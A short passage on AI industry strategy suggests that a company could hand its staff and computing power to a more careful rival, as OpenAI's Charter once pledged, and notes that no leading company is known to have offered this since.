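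A company could avoid handing the lead to a careless rival by giving its staff and computing power to a careful rival, as OpenAI's Charter once promised. That would remove a competitor and lengthen the careful company's lead. No leading company is known to have made such an offer since OpenAI dropped its promise.
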